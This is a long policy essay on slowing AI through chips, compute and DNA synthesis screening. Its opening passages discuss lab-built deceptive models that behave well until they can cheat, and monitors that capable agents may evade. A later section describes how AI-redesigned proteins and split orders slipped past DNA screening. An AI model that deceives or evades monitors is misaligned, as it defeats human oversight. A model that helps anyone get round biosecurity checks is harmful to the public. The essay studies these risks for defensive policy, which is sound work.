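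Preference training for helpfulness clearly falls on the unlocking side. It leads more people to use the model when it works, and a developer whose training fails has an unpleasant product and tries again. Companies already pay for it, so a charity with a limited budget should leave it to them. The case was harder to judge in 2017, because many researchers doubted that training on human judgements was practical, and an early demonstration gave safety researchers something to build on.

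Deliberately creating deceptive models in the laboratory is safety work that does not widen use, since no customer would ask for it. Christiano recommends building small examples of the failures that people fear in advanced AI, such as a model that behaves well until it has a chance to cheat. If researchers find that ordinary training produces such a model and that the usual checks miss it, developers have a reason to delay a release. One critic objects that a realistic example may need the same advances in capability as the future system it imitates. Researchers can limit that risk by using existing models and by publishing the failure without any method that makes the model more capable.

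A monitor that blocks an AI agent's harmful actions is the hardest of the three to classify. Like the air brake, it makes each use safer and persuades cautious customers to buy. If it stops 80 percent of harmful actions, use can grow fivefold before the number that get through returns to its old level. That calculation works for small frauds and deleted files, but not for a disaster that would be unacceptable even once, especially if the most capable agents are the ones that evade the monitor. The classification also depends on how the developer responds to alarms. The monitor mainly widens deployment if the developer only blocks each action and carries on, but it limits deployment if the developer commits in advance to withdrawing the model after a certain number of serious alarms and lets an outsider count them.

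## Chips and computing power

Most proposals for slowing AI through one of its complements focus on chips, because chips are much harder to copy than alignment techniques or other software.

### From lithography machines to power stations

Lithography machines use light to print the circuit patterns of AI chips onto discs of silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML makes machines that use it. A few factories, mainly TSMC's in Taiwan, use these machines to make chips that Nvidia and other companies design. Packaging plants then mount each processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor working. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory.

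After that, supply is less concentrated. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracks more than 5,000 data centres outside China and more than 1,000 inside it. It estimates American capacity at 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and Chinese capacity at over 24, though published estimates for China differ by a factor of fifteen. Not all of this capacity serves AI, and the electricity comes from ordinary grids, which have many other customers.

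A government has only a few firms to watch at the start of the chip supply chain, but thousands of sites at the end. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much power. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, considers the supply chain a significant source of leverage for anyone trying to restrain AI.

### American export controls since 2022

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia designed weaker chips that just met the limits. BIS tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to meet them. In December 2024 BIS also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory.

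Policy then changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, on terms that varied by country. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. The administration had begun requiring licences for the H20 in April, but in July it agreed to grant them. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 BIS began to consider such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

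Throughout this period, a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. According to BIS (2026), the rule of 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on physical shipments. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the site will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or any other country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

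"Significant" means more than 12 million units of a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. That is about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, a small fraction of the number needed to train a leading model. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across connected sites.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS saw a risk of resale, but exempts qualifying American-owned buyers. The rule makes it harder for chip factories to treat an unapproved designer's advanced chip as uncontrolled, and withdraws most of the Diffusion Rule, including controls on *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model.

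*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records of an investigation into diverted chips in Singapore.

The reversals probably weakened the controls. Each period of looser rules let Chinese companies buy chips they will keep using for years, while the threat of new limits gave them a reason to support domestic suppliers. A steady policy, whether strict or loose, would have avoided one of these effects.

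### Can researchers improve methods without more chips?

A chip shortage limits the size of the models a developer can train. The effect is much greater if the shortage also slows improvements in methods. Better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability to about a third each year, according to one widely used estimate.

Two economists tried to measure how easily research staff can replace research compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They assumed that each laboratory chose the cheapest mix of the two inputs. In that case

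ln(*K*/*H*) = *σ* × ln(*w*/*r*) + a constant

where *K* is research compute, *H* is the number of staff, *w* is the wage, *r* is the price of computing and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff, and the laboratories used much more of it per employee. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which makes the two inputs good substitutes.

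But there is another possible reason for the increase. Researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, and those models grew enormously. The second version of the study therefore counts how many such experiments a laboratory can afford, which adds a term for *T*, the computing power used to train its leading models:

ln(*K*/*H*) = *σ* × ln(*w*/*r*) + (1 − *σ*) × ln *T* + a constant

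The estimate then falls to −0.10. An elasticity cannot be negative, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that researchers cannot replace experiments at all. The two versions disagree because chips got cheaper while models got larger. The first version attributes the growth in computing per employee to cheaper chips, and the second attributes it mostly to larger models. Each chip provided a smaller share of what an experiment required, so the price of an experiment rose faster than wages.

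The data cannot settle the question, because Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute. They assumed it was a third of training compute at every laboratory in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes research compute rise in proportion to training compute, and in the second equation that pattern is evidence of an elasticity near zero. The first estimate does not have this problem, but it ignores model size.

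If a restriction cut research compute by 90 percent while staff stayed the same, and the two inputs had equal weights, 46 percent of the research effort would remain with an elasticity of substitution between compute and staff of 2.58, but only 10 percent with an elasticity of zero.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Peter Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the computing power used in the research that introduced each one. (Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is not the Barnett of Mechanize.) About half would have been possible under a cap equal to the computing power used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. About half would also have been possible with only eight H100 chips. A quarter of the innovations required almost no computation because they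 were faster ways to do the same arithmetic, but some of these still required many chips at once. The experiments for ZeRO, a method of splitting training across machines, used hardware about as fast as fifty H100s.

Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. The count probably understates how much computing power research needs, because it leaves out failed experiments and much of the later work that showed an innovation still helped in larger models. It also covers past innovations, and the computing power used to develop new ones has grown about two and a half times a year. If that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will need about a thousand H100s. But researchers under a cap would waste less computing power and look for ideas that need little of it to test.

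Counting innovations also ignores differences in their value. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where gains in efficiency came from. They removed well-known improvements from a small modern model, one or several at a time, and measured how much more computing it then needed. All the improvements together, including the change of basic design, made it only about eight times more efficient than its predecessor. An earlier study had estimated that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

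Gundlach and colleagues then compared the two designs at different sizes. The older design, the LSTM, reads text one word after another. The newer one, the *transformer*, underlies nearly all current language models. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 8 times at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a higher one, and to about 350 times when extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing a budget between model size and training data, added a factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted added a factor of 2.6. Because these gains multiply, they compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the transformer and Chinchilla scaling make up 88 percent of the total.

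These extrapolations are bold, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters and a small error in the measured trend would become a large one at the scale of 2023. Their total of 3,360 times is also below the earlier estimate, and the study omits methods developed since 2023, such as training models to reason at length. But the central finding helps explain Barnett's. The transformer's inventors needed only one machine with eight chips, so a computing cap would hardly have stopped them. It would have prevented most of the benefit, though, and might have hidden the invention's importance.

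Training compute has grown by a factor of about 4.5 a year. Suppose methods have improved threefold a year. If training compute were frozen and methods kept improving at the same rate, overall progress would continue at about 42 percent of its former speed. If improvement in methods slowed to 1.5-fold a year, roughly the rate Gundlach and colleagues find at small scale, overall progress would continue at about 16 percent. Chips are thus essential to progress at the frontier in either case, but a freeze would slow progress far more if improvements in methods depend on scale.

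### When AI does the research

AI systems now do part of AI research, which might let progress speed up without new chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model this feedback in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

Based on past trends, making methods 2.7 times more efficient raises the index by about 6.5 points. If each point makes AI research about 15 percent more productive, a 6.5-point rise multiplies research effort by roughly 2.7. Research effort and efficiency have grown at about the same rate in the past, so the extra effort produces another 2.7-fold gain in efficiency, and the process sustains itself. If each point adds less than 15 percent, each round of improvement is smaller than the last and the acceleration dies out.

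Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point recently raised engineers' productivity by about 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than a model from February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Engineers at Anthropic later reported that AI had made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9 percent per point, compounded. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points. However, 9 percent is an average over a period in which the effect was growing, so the latest models may add more per point.

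*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents a second, less reassuring model, in which a self-sustaining acceleration requires two improvements. AI must be able to do a growing share of research tasks, or the tasks that still need people will limit progress. It must also become more efficient, getting more research done with the same chips, or developers will have to spread a fixed stock of chips over more and more tasks. Both conditions held in 49 percent of simulations. Efficiency was usually the weaker of the two, and estimates of how fast it improves differ tenfold.

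Tadepalli's model counts only the chips that run AI researchers, not those needed for experiments or for training the next model. A shortage of either could stop the acceleration. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is closer to the truth, 49 percent is too high.

Chips remain important when AI replaces human researchers, because the AI researchers run on chips too. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by its own coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. A chip restriction would therefore limit both the experiments and much of the labour. But stopping the sale of new chips would come too late to prevent the acceleration if feedback were already strong enough to sustain itself on existing ones.

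### What happened in China

The controls have left China with far fewer chips than the United States. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each is slower. They expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but not to catch up, because export controls limit its access to what it needs most.

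Individual sites show the same gap. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to study Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. It has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, and they expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. A lack of electricity does not explain this. Horinger has up to 286 megawatts for AI, about 30 percent of the 946 megawatts that Epoch AI estimated for Colossus 2 in September. On those figures, Huawei gets only about a quarter as much computing from each watt as SpaceX does.

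China can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them, which takes more electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast expansion of China's electricity supply that could help narrow the gap. Chinese companies have also begun to use domestic chips for the less demanding work of running models for customers. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's newest chips already handled substantial traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode.

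Despite the shortage, Chinese models have been only months behind American ones, partly because Chinese companies had more computing power than they could buy legally at home. They rented the equivalent of about 1 million H100s abroad in 2026, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report that cites the South China Morning Post. The forecast for the end of 2027, made before the November rule, was 2.8 million. To rent even the 2026 amount without a licence, they would now need more than 1,300 unconnected data centres. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) lists smuggled Nvidia chips as another source, but there is no reliable public count of them.

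Parekh's third source is *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The stronger model's developer has already run the experiments, including the failed ones, so the copier can reach a similar level with far less computing power. In September 2026, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. The technique is common and legal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. People disagree about how much it has contributed to China's progress. In November, Reuters quoted an American official who said Washington saw it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

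This makes the Chinese experience weak evidence that chips matter little. The companies owned too few chips, but they could rent others and use distillation to benefit from computing done in America. The November rule is a better test because it came as American companies were also acting against distillation. Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses foreign chips entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times. Parekh's post depicts the American lead widening from between three and six months to nine months. The rule was ten days old when the post appeared, so neither figure measures its effect.

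### Shortages that nobody planned

Two other complements of AI have run short without any government restricting them. The first is memory. Android Authority reported in December 2026 that the market research firm IDC estimates AI orders and long-term supply agreements take about half of the world's memory capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone to cost 29 percent more in 2026 than in 2025. It also expects sales of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027.

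AI developers have suffered less from this shortage than people who buy cheap phones, because they can pay more. If a government restricted chips in general and let the market distribute them, the companies that expect to earn the most from a stronger model would likewise outbid universities, hospitals and safety researchers.

The second shortage is of electricity, specifically grid connections. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to use about twice as much power in 2030 as in 2025. In its *World Energy Outlook*, the agency also warns that grid delays and scarce equipment will hold back growth, as Asianet Newsable reported in November 2026. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support. Local opposition has added to the delays. According to Cunningham and colleagues, developers cancelled at least 20 American projects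 in the first three months of 2026.

These limits have not stopped the growth of computing power. Epoch AI estimated in October that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was still doubling about every nine months, though it had grown much faster in 2023. Grid delays are a poor way to slow AI deliberately because developers can move to another state or country, or build their own power plants. The delays also mainly affect the United States, whereas China has spare power but lacks chips.

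### Would holding back chips make AI safer?

Critics fear that a restriction would create an overhang, but the danger depends on what the government restricts. If it limits the size of training runs but lets factories keep making chips, unused computing power will accumulate. If the number of chips grows by a factor of 3.3 each year, there will be about eleven times as many at the end of a two-year limit, and developers could use them all to train one model. Limiting chip production instead would avoid this stockpile.

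Better methods could still accumulate in the meantime. In the appendix to their study, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of methods and *T* is training compute. Once *A* is larger than *T*, better methods don't increase capability until more chips arrive. But doubling *T* then makes *C* four times as large instead of twice as large. If methods really depend on scale in this way, a restriction would work well while it lasted, but capability would jump more when it ended. Carlsmith accepts that overhangs are a risk and argues against a single pause after which the race resumes. He wants developers to meet safety standards before each new stage so that capability rises in steps, which reduces the danger only if the restriction does not collapse first.

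Another objection is that controls push people to invent substitutes. Huawei's larger investment in chips and Chinese companies' use of distillation both fit this. Carlsmith is most worried about better methods, which are much harder to monitor than data centres. If the computing power needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's chips could match a leader who has paused in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. If the project with a tenth of the chips improved its methods only 1.5-fold a year, it would need almost six years. Carlsmith also points out that a pause would slow progress in methods, since fewer people would have the chips for experiments. He concludes that a large coalition of countries could use chip controls to prevent the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but probably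 not for decades.

Another objection is that export controls only change who is ahead, which is largely true of the American controls. BIS says they serve American leadership, and they place no limits on American laboratories. When factories are already selling all the chips they can make, a chip that Nvidia cannot sell in China will go to an American buyer. The total supply of chips stays the same, and the leading developers may get more of it.

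The controls could still help if the country in front used its lead to go more slowly, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". With a nine-month lead over China, American laboratories could spend six months on safety and still be ahead. But they also compete with each other, so Carlsmith thinks domestic regulation would have to make them all slow down. If Chinese models depend partly on distillation from American ones, they will also improve more slowly when American progress slows, so a slowdown would use up a little less of the lead.

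Slowing both countries would need an agreement. Carlsmith argues that they may have more incentive to keep one than many people assume, and illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose the chance of human extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if your rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. Racing makes sense if you expect your rival to race, because your own system is less dangerous and you would rather win. But if your rival holds back, racing raises the risk from 10 to 50 percent, and winning may not be worth that. Both countries could therefore prefer to go slowly, as long as each can trust the other to do the same. The example fails if one government thinks the danger is imaginary.

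During a delay, people would also die whom better medicine might have saved. Carlsmith estimates that about 0.75 percent of people die each year and puts the yearly risk of a non-AI catastrophe that ends humanity's prospects at 0.1 percent. Even if safe superintelligence eliminated both, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight future generations get. He thinks the first few years of extra safety research would easily achieve this. He is less sure about the side effects. An international authority strong enough to restrict AI could abuse its power, and democracies that slow down might lose their lead to authoritarian states.

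That argument assumes safety researchers can use the extra time, but they need chips too. A cut helps only if safety research depends on chips less than capability research does, and nobody has measured whether it does. Much safety research now consists of experiments on large models, and Carlsmith's main hope is for AI systems to do safety research in great quantity, which would take a lot of computing power. He therefore wants any restriction to set aside computing power for this work. Without such a reserve, the highest bidders would get the chips. Barnett describes one way to create it: each developer gets a fixed budget of computation on a shared cloud, and inspectors can approve more.

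### Chips that can prove where they are

Most of these policies depend on knowing who has chips and what they do with them. Regulators currently rely mainly on paperwork. Under the November rule, for example, a supplier needs a licence only if it knows that a data centre will serve restricted customers. Better verification would be a complement of restraint, and someone could speed up its development.

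The most developed idea is a location check. A chip answers a coded message from a server whose position is known, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds proves the chip is less than 300 kilometres away. A chip registered in Singapore could pass this test there but not in Beijing. Barnett suggests combining location checks with a central register of chips, so officials could enforce a limit on how many each company owns.

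Location checks would make smuggling harder, but they would not stop renting, because a chip in Malaysia can serve a Chinese laboratory while staying where its owner says it is. To detect this, officials would have to identify the data centre's customers or measure what the chips are used for. Carlsmith mentions several proposals. A meter could count a chip's operations and stop it when the owner's allowance runs out. A list of approved connections could prevent anyone from joining small groups of chips into a cluster large enough to train a leading model. A chip could also produce a signed record of a training run, which would let a developer show that it kept to a limit without revealing its methods.

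That last feature would address one of Carlsmith's main worries about treaties. An international body would have to check that a country's next step in AI development is safe before the country could take it, and the inspectors might pass the country's secrets to a rival. If inspectors could get some of the information they need from the chips, they would need to see less. One weakness of approved connections is that researchers are developing ways to train one model across many distant, loosely linked sites.

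Location checks are the most developed of these technologies. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built software that customers could choose to install to show where their chips are. Meters and signed training records need more work, especially to resist an owner who has years to tamper with the chip in a laboratory. The law has also moved slowly. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed compulsory location checks for exported chips. At the start of December 2026 Congress was considering stricter chip controls as part of its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun.

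Verification is a promising complement to speed up because it has little other use. For example, a chip that can prove its location doesn't train models any faster. But a flaw in the verification mechanism could let an attacker shut down a hospital's computers, and foreign buyers who distrust American chips may turn to Huawei. Verification might also increase sales by making governments willing to approve exports they would otherwise refuse. That would spread computing power more widely, though governments would know where it had gone.

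If the computing power sold each quarter keeps doubling every nine months, a requirement that new chips include a secure meter would cover most of the world's supply within a year and a half. At that rate, the chips sold in any eighteen months make up about three quarters of all the computing power sold up to that point. But designing a secure meter and building it into a chip takes several years, and no one can add it to the chips already in use, which is a reason to start early.

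## Screening of synthetic DNA orders

Restricting chips slows almost every use of AI, including safety research. A government can instead control something people need for one kind of misuse. A model might help somebody design a dangerous virus or toxin, but that person still needs physical DNA to make it. Laboratories often buy DNA from companies that make it to order, and those companies can refuse dangerous orders. This slows neither AI capability nor AI safety research, because nobody needs DNA to train a stronger model or to study whether a model deceives its users.

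### How companies check an order

In 2002 scientists built poliovirus from chemicals, which raised the possibility that someone could order the materials to make a pathogen by post. By the mid-2000s, private groups had developed screening software that DNA companies could use voluntarily, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

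A company that screens orders checks both the sequence and the customer. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, software compares the ordered DNA, and the protein it encodes, with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and flags close matches for further review. The company then considers whether the customer is who they claim to be, whether their institution is legitimate, and whether the stated purpose is plausible. An order for part of a dangerous virus may be reasonable from a vaccine laboratory but probably not from a buyer with no laboratory.

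The software could not screen orders alone because dangerous ones are so rare. Suppose ten orders in a million are dangerous, and the software catches 97 percent of them and flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. The company would have about 10,000 false alarms and ten real ones. Knowing who the customers are is the quickest way to tell the real alarms from the false ones.

### A test with proteins redesigned by AI

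Software that looks for similarity to known threats might miss a protein that does the same harm with a different sequence. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), using open-source AI protein design tools. They generated about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins (Science News, *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*) and ran the corresponding DNA sequences through the software that DNA companies use.

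The software flagged nearly all of the original proteins but far fewer of the redesigned ones. One tool flagged about 23 percent of the redesigned proteins and another flagged less than a quarter, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. The researchers then spent ten months preparing an update with people from industry and other organisations, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*. The updated tools missed about 3 percent.

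That figure covers the variants that computer predictions rated more likely to work like the original protein, according to the team's preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (2025). eWeek gives an average detection rate of 72 percent after the update, which probably includes many variants that would not work. The update clearly helped, but comparing 23 percent with 97 percent exaggerates the gain, because the first is one tool's result and the second is an average for selected variants.

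The whole test took place on computers, so nobody knows how many of the missed variants would have been harmful. Natalio Krasnogor, a synthetic biologist at Newcastle University, pointed out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening* that producing a working toxin in quantity takes expertise, equipment, time and money. A later laboratory study, which used harmless proteins to check the risk, suggested that the AI tools may not yet be able to make a protein that both keeps its function and differs enough to escape the updated software.

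### Orders in pieces

A buyer might also order a gene in several short pieces and join them later. In a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) divided 5,505 of the redesigned sequences into about 700,000 pieces of various lengths. They released the data only on request because it could help an attacker.

Two of the four tools still worked well on sequences as short as 50 *nucleotides*, the units that make up DNA. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous sequences and the other flagged too many harmless ones, though newer versions of both did better. The researchers scored each tool on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means every decision was right and 0 is no better than chance. At 50 nucleotides, the scores ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8. On a test with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences, a tool would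 score 0.8 if it caught 90 percent of the dangerous ones and flagged 10 percent of the harmless ones, and 0.5 if it caught 75 percent and flagged 25 percent.

The researchers used only sequences that at least three of the four tools had caught when the sequences were undivided. The results therefore show how much an attacker gains by dividing an order, rather than how often the tools would catch AI-designed sequences in general. The researchers also counted a sequence as caught if a tool flagged any of its pieces, which assumes that one company receives all the pieces.

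Dividing an order among companies can help or hurt the buyer. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out goals for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. The goals are for more than 80 percent of companies to screen orders and customers, and for 90 percent of companies to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose 80 percent of companies screen and each of those catches 90 percent of dangerous orders. A buyer who placed one dangerous order with a randomly chosen company would succeed 28 percent of the time. A buyer who needed a recognisable piece from each of three randomly chosen companies would get all three only about 2 percent of the time.

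That protection disappears if the buyer knows which companies do not screen, or if the pieces are too short to recognise. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want to keep attackers unsure which companies would let an order through. For very short pieces, Wittmann and colleagues expect that companies would need more evidence, such as information about the customer and other sequences in the same or other orders. Several companies would have to keep and share records before anyone could recognise a set of orders that look harmless separately.

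### American policy and the gap it leaves

The White House issued its first framework with requirements for buyers in April 2024, under President Biden's executive order on AI. As a condition of federal life sciences funding, researchers could buy synthetic DNA only from companies that followed the framework. These companies had to screen orders and suspicious customers, report orders that might be illegitimate, keep records and protect their data, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). They also had to declare that they met these requirements, and that declaration was the main evidence of compliance.

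In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the security non-profit NTI, explains the main changes. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They must also check customers and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test the software and the suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders through. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

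The certification scheme is much stronger than letting companies vouch for themselves, but it still covers only researchers with federal money. A company that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and can undercut companies that do. The scheme also conflicts with the aim of keeping attackers unsure, because researchers have to know which suppliers are certified, so attackers can work out which are not.

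Kevin Esvelt of MIT told *Science* that the policy would make misuse harder but that someone could still order many pieces below the 50-nucleotide limit from different suppliers. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would get enough money for so much work in so little time. Both comments appear in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of the magazine's report.

Only Congress can extend the duty to every seller. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would regulate screening, and NTI wants their sponsors to combine them early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for a law, as did leaders of American DNA companies, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The DNA companies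 would gain if their less careful competitors had to bear the same costs.

### Europe, and how many companies screen already

Britain's 2024 guidance left screening voluntary. In January, ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, noted that the European Commission had put screening into a biotechnology bill. The European Parliament and national governments have to adopt the bill before it becomes law. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to meet them. The rules would not reach a foreign company that sells only in its own country.

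Estimates of voluntary screening are poor. The forum post *More Than Just A, T, C, and G* says around 80 percent of orders are screened, without showing where the number comes from. Even if it is right, the share of companies that screen could be far smaller. If five large companies handled 80 percent of orders and screened them all, while forty small ones screened none, only 11 percent of companies would be screening. Many of the largest do screen, according to the open letter, but for an attacker, the number of companies that do not screen matters more.

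### What screening costs and what it misses

Screening comes closer than chip controls to stopping the dangerous use of a shared input without slowing the safe ones, because providers refuse only a tiny fraction of orders. Legitimate researchers still face delays and paperwork, and how much depends heavily on which sequences count as dangerous. The American health department's revised guidance recommends flagging any sequence that contributes to disease or toxicity, even if it comes from an organism that the law does not control. *A Sensitivity Study for Interpreting Nucleic Acid Sequence Screening* found that this raised the number of flagged sequences 4.5-fold in one data set.

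Much of that burden falls on people who study dangerous pathogens, including those who develop vaccines and tests, so screening could slow some of the defences against the same threat. A company could reduce the delay by verifying an institution once and handling its later orders quickly, but this would make it harder to catch an insider at a trusted institution.

Screening might also encourage the use of AI a little, as the miners' lamp encouraged mining. The White House presented OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) as a way to manage AI's risks while gaining its benefits in biology. AI companies can more easily justify releasing a model with extensive knowledge of biology if someone else checks what its users buy, and DNA companies bear the cost of those checks.

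A bigger weakness is that attackers may not need to order DNA. *Benchtop synthesisers* make it inside a laboratory, so no company receives an order to screen. The new American policy requires these machines to block any job that verified screening software has not approved, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that this requirement applies only to new machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many already in use but does not require them to. Gronvall also pointed out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparations, which help whatever the source of an outbreak.

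Still, the work is cheap compared with most ways of reducing risk from AI. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work on it full-time.

### Is laboratory skill the real bottleneck?

Some people doubt that screening matters much, because most people who obtained the DNA would lack the know-how that comes from practice, which biologists call *tacit knowledge*. If that is the bottleneck, neither an AI model nor the DNA would bring a novice close to making a weapon.

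*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices with the kind of lab work needed to build a virus. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. About half had access to the internet, and the rest had the internet plus the best AI models, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the three central tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

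But those percentages represent only four and five people. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent to succeed without AI and 40 percent with it, and sized the trial accordingly. With so few successes, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other results slightly favoured AI. In growing cells, 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without, and the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

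Bad advice also explains some of the failures. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a method before assembling them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, of whom 12 finished the task, which suggests that most of them lacked manual skill. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right pieces and method, so the success rate among people who chose correctly was 41 percent rather than 21 percent. The 29 may have been the most able participants, so the others might not have done as well with better advice. But the 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes found in the advice, which makes the trial a poor guide to what novices could do now.

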